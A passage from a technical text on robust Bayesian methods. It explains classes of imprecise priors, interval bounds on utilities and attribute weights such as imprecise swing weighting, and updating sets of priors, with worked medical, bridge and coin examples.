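An unrestricted q can also put all its probability on a single value. Few experts would believe in such a spike, but it can have a large effect if it falls on a value that fits the data well. Berger and Berliner therefore also consider contaminations that are symmetric and unimodal (with a single peak), and contaminations that leave the whole prior unimodal. Sivaganesan, in *Range of the Posterior Probability*, also requires the peak to stay where it was in the base prior.

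Ruggeri reports the effect of such limits for ε = 0.1 and a normal base prior with mean 0 and variance 1. After a measurement of 4 with a standard error of 1, the base prior gives a posterior mean of 2. The posterior mean ranges from 1.85 to 4.48 with arbitrary contaminations, and from 1.96 to 3.34 with symmetric unimodal ones centred at 0. Much of the upward range with arbitrary contaminations therefore comes from priors that the expert would have rejected.

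### Fixed probabilities and moments

An analyst can also do without a base prior and use only the probabilities the expert is willing to state:

Γ = {π : αᵢ ≤ π(Θᵢ) ≤ βᵢ, i = 1, …, m}

The quantile class contains every prior that gives each range of values Θᵢ a probability between αᵢ and βᵢ. The analyst can ask an expert for the probability of each range, or ask the expert to divide the possible values into equally likely ranges. The probabilities may also come from earlier experience. In Ruggeri's example, if 75% of light bulbs failed within two years, a bulb's lifetime has a 75% chance of being below two years.

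The quantile class is the closest to what the expert said, but it places no limit on how the probability is spread within each range. Ruggeri reproduces a calculation by Berger and O'Hagan with six ranges whose probabilities match a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The measurement is 1.5, with a standard error of 1. These are the results for four of the ranges:

| Range of θ | Prior probability | Posterior, normal prior | Posterior, quantile class | Posterior, unimodal priors only |
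|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.26 | 0.103 | 0.024 to 0.272 | 0.095 to 0.166 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.390 | 0.208 to 0.600 | 0.322 to 0.447 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.16 | 0.390 | 0.265 to 0.625 | 0.353 to 0.473 |
| above 2 | 0.08 | 0.110 | 0 to 0.229 | 0 to 0.156 |

A prior reaches 0.625 for the range from 1 to 2 only if it puts that range's whole 16% on exactly 1.5, the measured value, and puts the probability of every other range as far from 1.5 as possible. Nobody would hold such a prior before seeing the data. When the class admits only unimodal priors, the interval's width falls from 0.36 to 0.12. An analyst who reported the wider interval would blame the expert's vagueness for uncertainty that comes from absurd priors. However, Pericchi notes that limiting the shape of the priors makes the calculations harder.

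A related class fixes averages:

Γ = {π : ∫ hᵢ(θ) π(θ) dθ = aᵢ, i = 1, …, m}

If h(θ) = θ, the condition fixes the mean, and adding a condition with h(θ) = θ² also fixes the variance. If h is 1 inside a range and 0 outside it, the condition fixes the probability of that range, so this class includes quantile classes with exact probabilities. Fixing the mean alone rules out very little. For example, if an expert expects a component to fail in 10% of trials, the class still includes a prior that gives a 90% chance that it never fails and a 10% chance that it always does.

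Conditions on averages are more useful when the expert can answer questions about things that people can observe. Ruggeri considers a repairable system whose first failure comes after time s with probability exp(−Msᵝ), where M is known and β is not. The expert doesn't need to have a view about β. If the expert thinks the chance of surviving past time s lies between l and u, the analyst keeps every prior for β that satisfies

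l ≤ ∫ exp(−Msᵝ) π(β) dβ ≤ u

### Bounds on the density

Spikes can also be excluded by limiting the height of the curve. A density-bounded class requires L(θ) ≤ π(θ) ≤ U(θ) at every value of θ, for two chosen functions L and U. Lavine shows that it is a special case of ε-contamination, in which L supplies the base prior and the gap between L and U limits the contamination. The density-ratio class is similar, but allows the analyst to rescale the density before comparing it with the bounds:

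Γ = {π : L(θ) ≤ cπ(θ) ≤ U(θ) for all θ, for some c > 0}

Only the relative heights of the density now matter. When L is always positive, the condition is that π(θ)/π(θ′) is at most U(θ)/L(θ′) for any two values, so the analyst can ask how many times as likely one value could be as another. If the doctor thinks neither disease nor health could be more than three times as likely as the other, L is 1 and U is 3 for both states. The probability of disease then ranges from 1/(1 + 3) to 3/(3 + 1), or 0.25 to 0.75. In general, the lower probability of an event is the area under L inside the event, divided by that area plus the area under U outside it.

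Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, chose the density-ratio class of priors partly because updating it by Bayes' rule gives another density-ratio class, whose bounds are the original bounds multiplied by the likelihood.

Choosing L and U is harder. One easy choice is to multiply a base prior by a constant ε to get L and divide it by ε to get U, but Lavine points out that every prior in the class has the same kind of tails as the base prior. For example, with a standard normal base prior and ε = 0.5, the upper probability that θ is above 4 is only about 0.0001. To allow for surprises, L should have lighter tails than U. If L is half the standard normal density and U is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the two curves touch at 0, U is higher everywhere else, and the upper probability that θ is above 4 rises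 to about 0.04. Pericchi describes a similar proposal that uses an assessed prior for L and a standard "non-informative" prior for U that touches L at its highest point.

*Eliciting density ratio classes* proposes a method in which experts answer ordinary questions about quantiles or probabilities instead of drawing the two curves themselves. They may give an interval rather than an exact figure. Wang and colleagues explain that the analyst then agrees with the expert on general shapes for L and U, and a computer finds the smallest class that fits the intervals. If no expert is available, Wang and colleagues suggest starting from a precise prior and setting L and U to cover reasonable departures from it.

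### Walley's beta class

When the unknown quantity is a proportion, such as the fraction of patients who respond to a drug, analysts often use the beta distribution. The statistician Peter Walley built a class from it in 1996. Each prior has a mean t, between 0 and 1, and a strength s, above 0:

p(θ) ∝ θ^(st − 1) (1 − θ)^(s(1 − t) − 1)

The prior mean t is the probability of a success on the next trial. The strength s is the number of observations the prior is worth. After k successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (st + k)/(s + n), which *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) describes as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion. If t = 0.5 and s = 10, six successes in ten trials give a posterior mean of 0.55, halfway between 0.5 and 0.6. The analyst can choose s by asking how many observations should carry as much weight as the prior.

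For someone with no prior information, Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. Before any data, the probability of a success on the next trial can therefore take any value in that range. After k successes in n trials, it ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). *Imprecise Beta Model*, a function for the statistical language R, uses s = 2 by default, which gives a range of 0.50 to 0.67 after six successes in ten trials. An expert who knows something about the proportion can use a narrower range for t.

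The width of this interval is s/(n + s), so s needs a ceiling to ensure that the interval narrows as data accumulate. Bradley points out in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* that if the class contains every beta prior, the range is still 0 to 1 after any amount of data. With s = 10,000, for example, six successes in ten trials leave the posterior mean at about 0.01 if t is 0.01 and at about 0.99 if t is 0.99. More data would overcome these two priors, but the class would always contain stronger ones. Rinard similarly objects in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that spreading belief over the whole interval from 0 to 1 sometimes makes it impossible to learn from experience.

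Choosing a low value of s also means assuming that the first two trials will probably have the same result. Before any data, the probability that they have different results is 2st(1 − t)/(s + 1), which is at most one third when s = 2. Someone who expects a fairly even mixture of successes and failures would think this too low and should choose a larger s.

The class also includes priors that nobody would hold, such as one with t = 0.001 for a drug about which nothing is known. Pericchi accounts for this by distinguishing a class of reasonable priors, each of which someone might believe, from a reasonable class of priors, which as a whole represents near-ignorance. Only the bounds of the whole class matter for representing near-ignorance, so removing the extreme values of t would defeat the purpose.

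### Several unknown quantities

Classes of priors that work well for one unknown quantity often work badly for several. Lavine gives an example with two yes-or-no quantities, in which each of the four combinations can have a probability of at most one half. Even with this limit, the probability of "yes" for either quantity can be anything from 0 to 1.

Experts often give a separate prior for each quantity and say nothing about how the quantities are related. If two components each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that both fail can be anything from 0 to 0.1, unless the analyst has a reason to assume independence.

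Separate density-ratio classes have a different drawback, which is that the class can become very large when they are combined. One measure of a class's size is the area under U divided by the area under L. If the analyst multiplies the bounds for separate quantities together, these ratios multiply too, so ten quantities with a ratio of 2 each give a ratio of 1,024. Wang and colleagues warn that the results are too cautious when there are many parameters. The analyst can instead use a class for one quantity at a time and fixed priors for the rest, but this misses the effect of changing several priors together.

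Mixture classes are more promising. Each prior is an average of smooth densities:

Γ = {π : π(θ) = ∫ π(θ | α) g(α) dα, g ∈ G}

The analyst chooses the densities π(θ | α) and varies only the weights g, so the resulting priors are smooth and have no spikes. In *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, Bose found that mixtures work with several parameters, whereas results for density-ratio classes with shape constraints did not extend well to that case. Bose says the main difficulty is turning what the expert knows into a suitable class of mixtures.

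### Are the end points arbitrary?

All these classes need exact limits, such as a value for ε or a range for t. If the doctor can't justify a prior of exactly 0.5, it is hard to see how they could justify a range of exactly 0.25 to 0.75. Picard and Vander Wiel acknowledge that two almost identical priors can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same reasoning seems to call for sets of sets of priors, and so on indefinitely.

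One reply is that a set with imprecise bounds is still much better than a single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defends stopping at sets on practical grounds. A model of belief needs only as much detail as the problem requires, just as a model of the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus.

A better reply is that the exact end points often make no difference to the decision. In the medical example, suppose treatment is worth 0.7 and the test is negative. Treating is then the better option only if the prior probability of disease is above about 0.56. Ranges of 0.2 to 0.8, 0.25 to 0.75 and 0.3 to 0.7 all leave the choice open. The objection has more force if the upper limit is close to 0.56, because a range ending at 0.55 would settle the choice and one ending at 0.6 would not. The analyst should then tell the doctor about the threshold and ask whether they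 can rule out a higher prior, which is easier than giving an exact probability. If the doctor isn't sure, the higher priors stay in the set.

Getting the limits badly wrong is a more serious problem. Picard and Vander Wiel warn that an overconfident expert makes the set of priors too small, while a cautious committee that includes everyone's prior can make it too large. They recommend simulating predictions from the most extreme priors and checking whether they cover the expert's beliefs. In the detonator example, this check confirmed that the scientist's intuition about one-in-a-million events was limited.

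### A distribution over priors

Another objection is that the analyst could avoid sets by giving each prior a probability of its own. If μ(p) is the weight on prior p, the overall probability of an event X is

p*(X) = Σ μ(p) p(X)

This is a second-order or hierarchical model, but p* is itself a single precise prior. The two specialists' priors are 0.25 and 0.75. If the doctor weights them 0.3 and 0.7 instead of equally, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which is enough to reverse the recommendation. So the doctor needs exact weights for the specialists, which may be even harder to justify than an exact probability of disease. Picard and Vander Wiel make the same point about the detonators, that a hierarchical prior would be more spread out but the answer would look just as precise.

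Second-order models have an advantage because their weights can change as data arrive. Lassiter argues that they are better than sets at representing how people learn. In the medical example, the specialist with a prior of 0.25 gave a negative test a probability of 0.75, and the other gave it 0.45. If each specialist started with a weight of 0.5, the negative result raises the first specialist's weight to 0.625. A set keeps both specialists after the test but doesn't record that one predicted the result better.

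A second-order model is therefore the better choice when there is evidence for the starting weights, such as the specialists' past accuracy. Without such evidence, the analyst would have to invent the weights. In one intermediate approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gärdenfors and Sahlin, the analyst keeps the set of priors and adds an index of how reliable each one is.

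## Setting bounds on the utility function

An analyst can elicit values in much the same way as probabilities, by offering choices and recording the answers as constraints on the utility function.

### From preferences to constraints

In the medical example, the patient preferred the treatment to a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Every utility function in the set must then satisfy

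u(treatment) ≥ 0.6 u(best) + 0.4 u(worst)

This inequality puts no limit on the utility of treatment until the analyst fixes the anchors, which are the utilities of the worst and best outcomes. Setting them to 0 and 1 gives u(treatment) ≥ 0.6.

*Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) rescales each utility function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. This gives every function the same anchor outcomes only if the decision maker has ranked one outcome above all the others and another below them. If two outcomes could each be the best and the decision maker hasn't ranked them against each other, some functions assign 1 to the first and others to the second, so their values aren't on a common scale. Fixing the utilities of two outcomes that the decision maker can rank avoids this problem, but the choice of outcomes can affect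 which options some decision rules reject.

### A range for one parameter

As with priors, the simplest set comes from a familiar family with a parameter that varies. For gambles over money, one such family is the exponential utility function. If the anchors are $0 and $1,000, and x is an amount in thousands of dollars, it is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−cx)) / (1 − e^(−c))

The parameter c measures risk aversion. The larger it is, the smaller the sure sum a person will accept in place of a gamble. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $300, prefers a sure $450 to the gamble, and can't choose when the sum is in between. Then u(0.3) is at most 0.5 and u(0.45) is at least 0.5, so c lies between about 0.4 and 1.8. The utility of a sure $500 is then between 0.55 and 0.71.

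Two answers are enough to bound the utility of every amount, but the bounds are narrow partly because the analyst assumes an exponential utility function. With an exponential function, adding the same sum to every prize never changes the ranking of two gambles, whereas many people take risks more readily as they get richer. If the analyst assumes only that more money is better and that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, the utility of $500 could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.83 given the same two answers. An analyst who relies on the narrower range should test it with another question. For example, someone who prefers $500 to a 75% chance of $1,000 doesn't fit any exponential function in the set.

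### Classes of loss functions

In many statistical problems the options are numbers, such as estimates of an unknown quantity θ. Statisticians then usually work with a loss function, which measures how bad it is to choose a when the truth is θ. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so the best choice has the lowest expected loss. A quantile loss function charges one rate for each unit by which a is too high and another for each unit by which it is too low:

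L(a, θ) = c₁(a − θ) if a ≥ θ, and c₂(θ − a) if a < θ

Raising a slightly increases the loss by c₁ per unit if θ is below a and reduces it by c₂ per unit if θ is above a. The expected effects balance when the posterior probability that θ is below a equals p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂). The best choice of a is therefore the p-quantile of the posterior, which depends on c₁ and c₂ only through their ratio.

For example, suppose the height a dyke needs has a normal posterior with a mean of 4 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and each metre of shortfall costs three to nine times as much as a metre of excess. Then p lies between 0.75 and 0.9, and the best height lies between 4.34 and 4.64 m. Arias, Hernández and colleagues prove in *Bayesian Robustness with Quantile Loss Functions* that these are also the heights that no other height beats at every cost ratio in the range. Expected loss falls as the height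 rises to its best value, then increases. A height of 5 m is therefore worse than 4.64 m at every one of these cost ratios, while for any two heights between 4.34 and 4.64 m, each is better than the other at some ratio.

If the posterior mean can lie anywhere from 3.9 to 4.1 m across the set of priors, the range of heights widens to 4.24 to 4.74 m. More data can narrow this range even if the costs remain as uncertain as before. For example, with a mean of 4 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, only heights between 4.07 and 4.13 m remain.

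Arias and colleagues give an example in which p runs only from 0.45 to 0.48, but the prior can be any distribution that gives ten ranges of θ their stated probabilities. No choice from −2.53 to 2.53 can be ruled out. The 0.45 and 0.48 quantiles of a single smooth posterior are usually close together, so most of the width of this range must come from the priors, and further questions about losses would barely narrow it.

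Arias and colleagues prove a similar result for families of convex loss functions, a broader category in which each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before. Squared error is convex, and so is every quantile loss. But the class of all convex losses is too wide to use without further limits. Because it includes quantile losses with p close to 0 and close to 1, almost no value of θ that is possible under the posterior could be ruled out. The analyst needs at least a rough limit on how unequally the loss can weight overestimates and underestimates.

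### Partial rankings of outcomes and differences

Some people can't answer questions about gambles but can rank some of the outcomes. They may also be able to rank differences, by judging that one improvement is bigger than another. Jansen and colleagues suggest asking people who have objects a and b whether they would rather exchange a for c or b for d. They expect to get many rankings of outcomes but few of differences.

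The analyst then keeps every utility function that agrees with all the answers:

- If a is at least as good as b, then u(a) ≥ u(b).
- If moving from b to a is at least as big an improvement as moving from d to c, then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

A patient's comparisons between outcomes can bound their utilities even if the patient gives no numbers. Suppose a patient ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as perfect health, a cure with mild side effects, a cure with severe side effects, and no cure, and utility is scaled from 0 for no cure to 1 for perfect health. If the patient considers going from no cure to a cure with severe side effects a bigger improvement than going from there to perfect health, the cure with severe side effects has a utility above 0.5. If going from severe to mild side effects is also a bigger improvement than going from mild side effects to perfect health, the cure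 with mild side effects has a utility above 0.75.

To test whether a set of answers is consistent, Jansen and colleagues use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. They find the largest margin ε by which every strict comparison can hold at once. If this margin is zero, no utility function fits the answers. This happens, for example, when someone prefers c to a but thinks that moving from b to a is at least as big an improvement as moving from b to c. In the patient's case the largest margin is 1/7, so the answers are consistent.

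The upper limits are still weak, because both cures could have utilities just below 1. Jansen and colleagues deal with this by requiring every strict comparison to hold by at least some amount δ, which they call the granularity. It can represent the smallest difference that the decision maker notices. The effect in the example is large:

| Granularity δ | Severe side effects | Mild side effects |
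|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 to 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.83 to 0.90 |

Few people could say what their own δ is. Jansen and colleagues therefore propose raising δ until the chosen decision rule separates two options, then asking whether the decision maker is willing to ignore differences smaller than that. This is better than asking for δ directly, but the decision maker may say no, and the analyst has to accept that answer.

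An expected utility calculation needs utilities that describe choices between gambles, and a person's sense of which improvement is bigger may not match those choices. The analyst can check this in simple cases. For example, the patient's first comparison of differences implies that severe side effects are better than an even chance of perfect health or no cure. If the patient would rather take the gamble, the analyst shouldn't use the comparison.

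### Weights on several attributes

When outcomes differ in several respects, called attributes, analysts usually score each attribute separately and add up the results:

U(a₁, …, aₙ) = k₁U₁(a₁) + … + kₙUₙ(aₙ)

Here U₁ is the utility of the first attribute alone, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and k₁ is its weight. The weights sum to 1. Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, observe that people can often score single attributes easily but find it much harder to weigh them against each other.

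An attribute's weight depends on the range of levels under consideration. Cost deserves little weight if every option costs between $1.0 million and $1.1 million, even for someone who cares a lot about money. Swing weighting accounts for this. The decision maker imagines an outcome with every attribute at its worst level and picks the attribute whose "swing" to its best level would be the biggest improvement. The decision maker gives that swing 100 points and scores the others in proportion, and the analyst divides each score by the total to get the weights.

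Troffaes and Sahlin object that the standard procedure states no connection between the points and choices between gambles, although the analyst will later multiply the utilities by probabilities. They also find the outcomes unnatural, since all but one of the attributes are at their worst. Their method uses gambles over outcomes that the decision maker can easily imagine, and the decision maker can answer with a range.

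### Imprecise swing weighting

Suppose a town is repairing an old bridge and cares about the bridge's traffic capacity (A) and historic appearance (B). "Losing" an attribute means it falls from its best level to its worst. The method has five steps.

1. **Choose comparable outcomes.** With n attributes the analyst needs n + 1 outcomes, including one that is at least as good as the rest and one that is at most as good. The town uses three: keeping both attributes, losing only B and losing only A, which it considers the worst.
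2. **Bracket each intermediate outcome with lotteries.** The town would rather face a 40% chance of losing A than lose B for certain. It would rather lose B for certain than face a 60% chance of losing A. Between those figures it can't choose.
3. **Turn the brackets into linear inequalities.** Losing A lowers utility by k_A and losing B lowers it by k_B. The answers therefore mean that 0.4k_A ≤ k_B ≤ 0.6k_A, with k_A + k_B = 1.
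4. **List the extreme weights.** The ratio of B's weight to A's lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, A's weight is 1/1.4, or 0.714, and at 0.6 it is 1/1.6, or 0.625. The extreme pairs are (0.714, 0.286) and (0.625, 0.375).
5. **Check consistency.** At least one set of weights must satisfy all the inequalities. Here a whole range does.

In general, if r₀ is the worst of the chosen outcomes and rₙ the best, the answers for each intermediate outcome rⱼ give

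(1 − α)U(r₀) + αU(rₙ) ≤ U(rⱼ) ≤ (1 − β)U(r₀) + βU(rₙ)

where α is the largest chance of rₙ at which the decision maker finds rⱼ at least as good as the gamble, and β is the smallest chance at which they find the gamble at least as good as rⱼ. For the town, these are 0.4 and 0.6.

An option's utility is linear in the weights, so its highest and lowest values occur at the extreme weights. Suppose one design scores 0.9 on A and 0.2 on B, and another scores 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B. The first has a utility between 0.64 and 0.70, and the second between 0.61 and 0.65. The first is better unless B's weight is more than 0.57 times A's. The analyst can therefore go back to the town and ask only whether losing B is worse than a 57% chance of losing A.

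Suppose the town adds cost as a third attribute, C, and judges that losing C is as bad as a 10% to 20% chance of losing A. There are now four extreme sets of weights:

| B/A | C/A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.353 | 0.059 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

The analyst should keep the weights in each row together. Separate ranges of 0.556 to 0.667 for A, 0.250 to 0.353 for B and 0.059 to 0.125 for C would allow weights of 0.556, 0.353 and 0.091. The ratio of B to A would then be 0.63, which the town has ruled out. With one bracket for each attribute except the reference, the number of rows doubles with every new attribute, so the crayfish expert's four attributes produced eight rows. For large problems, Sahlin and colleagues suggest giving the inequalities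 directly to an optimisation program.

The choice of outcomes in the first step affects whether the answers give useful bounds on the weights. Suppose the town had compared an outcome halfway up on both attributes with gambles between keeping everything and losing everything. That outcome has a utility of 0.5 whatever the weights are, so a bracket of 0.4 to 0.6 would not narrow the weights, and a bracket of 0.6 to 0.7 would rule out all of them. Troffaes and Sahlin prove that some designs avoid both problems for every possible answer. One such design starts from a reference outcome with the same score on every attribute and lowers one attribute at a time by the same amount.

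Their illustration uses five attributes and invented answers. Each comparison lowers one attribute by a third of its scale, which is closer to what a manager might face than a total loss. The brackets are 0.1 or 0.2 wide, and the resulting range for each attribute's weight is at most 0.08 wide, so moderately vague answers can still produce fairly tight weights.

### Interval SMART/SWING

In an older method, the decision maker states ratios directly, without gambles. SMART gives the least important attribute 10 points and scores the others upwards from there, while swing weighting scores downwards from 100. Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Salo (2005), in *Decision Support by Interval SMART/SWING*, generalise both by letting any attribute serve as the reference and letting the decision maker answer with intervals. If A is the reference, the town would say that B matters 0.4 to 0.6 times as much as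 A, which gives the same constraints as the lotteries did.

Mustajoki and colleagues ran a simulation study to develop guidelines for the procedure, partly to find which reference attribute lets the analyst reject the most options. Their advice, reported by Gomes, Rangel and Leal Junior in *Treatment of uncertainty through the interval smart/swing weighting method*, is to use the attribute with the least imprecision, or the most important attribute if the imprecision seems about equal.

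The bridge example shows how a vague reference widens the bounds. With A as the reference, the ratio of C to A lies between 0.1 and 0.2. If the town had used B instead, the same views would have led it to say that A matters 1.67 to 2.5 times as much as B, and C 0.17 to 0.5 times as much. Together, these two ranges allow the ratio of C to A to be anything from 0.07 to 0.3, because both include the uncertainty about B.

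Interval SMART/SWING is easier to explain than imprecise swing weighting, which asks about gambles. Sahlin and colleagues found that their expert still had conceptual difficulty with gambles after a practice stage, though the practice helped a good deal, and they recommend a facilitator who understands the procedure well. However, interval SMART/SWING relies on judgements such as "half as important", which can mean several things and which a decision maker may make without thinking about the levels at stake. The lottery questions are worth the extra effort when the outcomes are uncertain, but the simpler method is usually enough when they are practically certain.

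Other statements can limit the weights too. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews methods that accept rankings, ratios and ranked differences between weights, all of which give linear constraints. A statement such as "the most important attribute is either A or B" is harder to handle. The weights (0.42, 0.18, 0.40) and (0.18, 0.42, 0.40) both satisfy it, but their average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), makes C the most important, so the analyst has to treat the two cases separately.

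### What the additive form rules out

The additive form assumes that the value of improving one attribute doesn't depend on the level of any other. Suppose the town compares two gambles. The first gives an even chance of keeping both attributes or losing both. The second gives an even chance of losing only A or only B. Under the additive form, both have an expected utility of 0.5, whatever the weights. A town anxious to keep at least one attribute will prefer the second gamble, and widening the range of weights can't represent that preference.

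The lottery brackets don't reveal the problem either. One way to represent such a town is to add an interaction term, where a and b are the scores on the two attributes:

U = k_A a + k_B b + k_AB ab

With coefficients of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, losing A lowers utility by 0.4 and losing B lowers it by 0.2. Losing B is then as bad as a 50% chance of losing A, which would also be true with additive weights of 0.67 and 0.33. But under those additive weights, losing A would lower utility by 0.67, so the analyst should also ask about the two gambles.

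Letting two attributes interact adds only one unknown coefficient, which the analyst can bound like any other, but letting every combination of five attributes interact raises the number of coefficients from five to 31. Sahlin and colleagues accept that the additive form is quite restrictive but use it because relaxing it makes the questioning far more complicated. Gomes and colleagues mention an easier remedy, which is to group attributes that depend on each other into one. The town could score "capacity and appearance" as a single attribute and keep the additive form for the rest.

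Troffaes and Sahlin also require exact scores on each attribute. If both a weight and a score are uncertain, the inequalities contain their product, which they warn leads to non-linear optimisation. For an additive utility, the analyst can often avoid this by treating each product kᵢUᵢ(aᵢ) as a single unknown. For example, if a medium capacity has a score between 0.3 and 0.5, its contribution to utility lies between 0.3 and 0.5 times that of the highest capacity, which is a linear constraint on the two contributions.

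### Inconsistent answers

If the analyst asks for one bracket per intermediate outcome and chooses the questions well, any answers will be consistent with each other. Their consistency is therefore not evidence that they are accurate, and the analyst needs extra questions to test them. In the bridge example, the ranges for B and C relative to A imply that losing C is as bad as a 17% to 50% chance of losing B. If the analyst asks the town for this figure directly, an answer of 30% to 40% narrows the set of possible weights, while an answer of 60% to 70% means that no weights satisfy all three answers.

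Salo and Hämäläinen distinguish two ways of dealing with inconsistency. In consistency restoration, the decision maker revises or withdraws earlier statements until the rest agree. A computer can find the smallest set of statements to remove, but these may be the ones the decision maker is most confident in. In consistency preservation, the analyst works out what the earlier answers imply and shows the decision maker the permitted range before each new question. This prevents contradictions, but someone who has just seen the range of 17% to 50% may pick a figure inside it for that reason alone, so the new answer no longer checks the earlier ones.

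It is better to ask first and show the implied range afterwards. Sahlin and colleagues similarly recommend telling the expert about any inconsistency and asking them to reconsider. If the contradiction remains, the analyst can widen the brackets the expert is least sure of. Salo and Hämäläinen point out that narrow statements settle more comparisons than broad ones but are more likely to conflict. An expert who keeps contradicting narrow brackets has probably stated their preferences more precisely than they know them.

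### One person's doubt or several people's disagreement

A range of 0.4 to 0.6 for a weight ratio can come from one council member who can't choose a figure, or from two members, one certain of 0.4 and the other of 0.6. It can also come from an analyst who doesn't know enough about the members' preferences. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a company that has seen only some of its customers' choices. The customers may know exactly what they want, and the company can narrow the range by collecting more data.

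The right response depends on whether the range reflects one council member's hesitation or a disagreement between two confident members. A hesitant member may become surer after seeing drawings of the finished bridge or visiting a similar one. Two confident members need to negotiate, and asking them more about their preferences will only confirm that they disagree. The hesitant member also regards 0.5, the middle of the range, as a reasonable figure, while neither confident member accepts it.

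As with the free pairing of priors and utilities, separate ranges for the weights can create views that nobody holds. Suppose one member gives ratios of 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, and another gives 0.6 and 0.1. If the analyst records only the two ranges, the set includes the pair 0.6 and 0.2, which gives capacity less weight than either member does. Group software makes it easy to create such combinations. Hamalainen and Kettunen's *On-line Group Decision Support by HIPRE 3+ Group Link*, for example, describes a program that merges the members' individual models into a single interval model during a meeting. The analyst should also record each member's answers, so that the group can see whether members disagree about any designs left unranked or are each undecided.

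## Updating every prior in the set

Once the analyst has set the bounds and collected the data, the next step is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keep every result. If Γ is the set of priors and x the data, the set of posteriors is

Γₓ = {π(θ | x) : π ∈ Γ}, where π(θ | x) = p(x | θ) π(θ) / m(x)

Here m(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ is the probability of the data under the prior π. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls updating every prior in this way the generalized Bayes rule and describes it as the most widely used rule for updating sets of priors. The lower posterior probability of an event is its smallest probability under any of the posteriors. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* interprets this as the least credibility the event can have, whichever prior in the set one assumes.

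A convex set contains infinitely many priors, but the analyst only has to update its corners. If a prior mixes π₁ and π₂ with weights λ and 1 − λ, its posterior mixes their posteriors with weights proportional to λm₁(x) and (1 − λ)m₂(x). The posterior of a mixture therefore always lies between the two posteriors. The doctor's prior of 0.5 is an equal mixture of the specialists' 0.25 and 0.75. A negative test shifts the weights to 0.625 and 0.375, as in the second-order model, and the posterior is 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.25. Cozman (1997), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, uses this property of mixtures to compute bounds in models with many linked variables.

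### The beta class

Walley's beta class is the easiest to update. Multiplying a beta prior by the likelihood of k successes in n trials gives

θ^(st − 1) (1 − θ)^(s(1 − t) − 1) × θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) = θ^(st + k − 1) (1 − θ)^(s(1 − t) + n − k − 1)

The result is another beta density, with strength s + n and mean (st + k)/(s + n). If t runs from t₁ to t₂, the posterior mean spans a range of width s(t₂ − t₁)/(s + n). Suppose s = 2, t runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and there are 3 successes in 10 trials. The posterior mean then runs from 3.2/12 to 4.8/12, or 0.267 to 0.400, so the width falls from 0.8 to 0.133. With 30 successes in 100 trials, the range would be 0.296 to 0.312.

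The bounds still depend on s. Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, considers six successes in seven trials, followed by a bet that wins 1 if the next trial succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. The bet is worth taking if the probability of success is above 0.8, and otherwise the opposite bet is better. With t free to take any value between 0 and 1, the results are:

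| Strength s | Probability of success on the next trial |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.818 to 0.864 |
| 1 | 0.750 to 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.667 to 0.889 |

Only the first range settles which bet to take. Cattaneo argues that a set of priors is not clearly more robust than a single prior, because someone still has to choose s. But each range in the table contains the one above it, so an analyst who is unsure whether s should be 1 or 2 can use 2 and cover both. A single prior offers no such safe choice, since with t = 0.5, s = 1 gives 0.813 and s = 2 gives 0.778, which lead to opposite bets.

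### Bounds under ε-contamination

For the ε-contamination class with arbitrary contaminations, the bounds on an event A take a little more work. Let m₀ be the probability that the base prior gave to the data, P₀ the base prior's posterior probability for A, and L(θ) the likelihood. Under the prior (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

P(A | x) = [(1 − ε)m₀P₀ + εa] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + ε(a + b)]

where a is the integral of L(θ)q(θ) over the values of θ inside A, and b is the same integral over the values outside. Raising a increases the fraction, and raising b reduces it. To get the upper bound, the contamination should therefore put all its probability on the value inside A with the highest likelihood, L_in. To get the lower bound, it should put everything on the value outside A with the highest likelihood, L_out. The bounds are

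upper = [(1 − ε)m₀P₀ + εL_in] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL_in]

lower = (1 − ε)m₀P₀ / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL_out]

*Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* credits the closed-form solution to the statistician Peter Huber, who published it in 1973.

Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses, and A is the event that it favours heads, meaning that its chance of heads, θ, is above 0.5. The base prior is uniform and ε is 0.1, so the prior probability of A runs from 0.45 to 0.55. The formulas need four numbers:

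- A uniform prior makes every number of heads from 0 to 10 equally likely, so m₀ is 1/11, or 0.0909.
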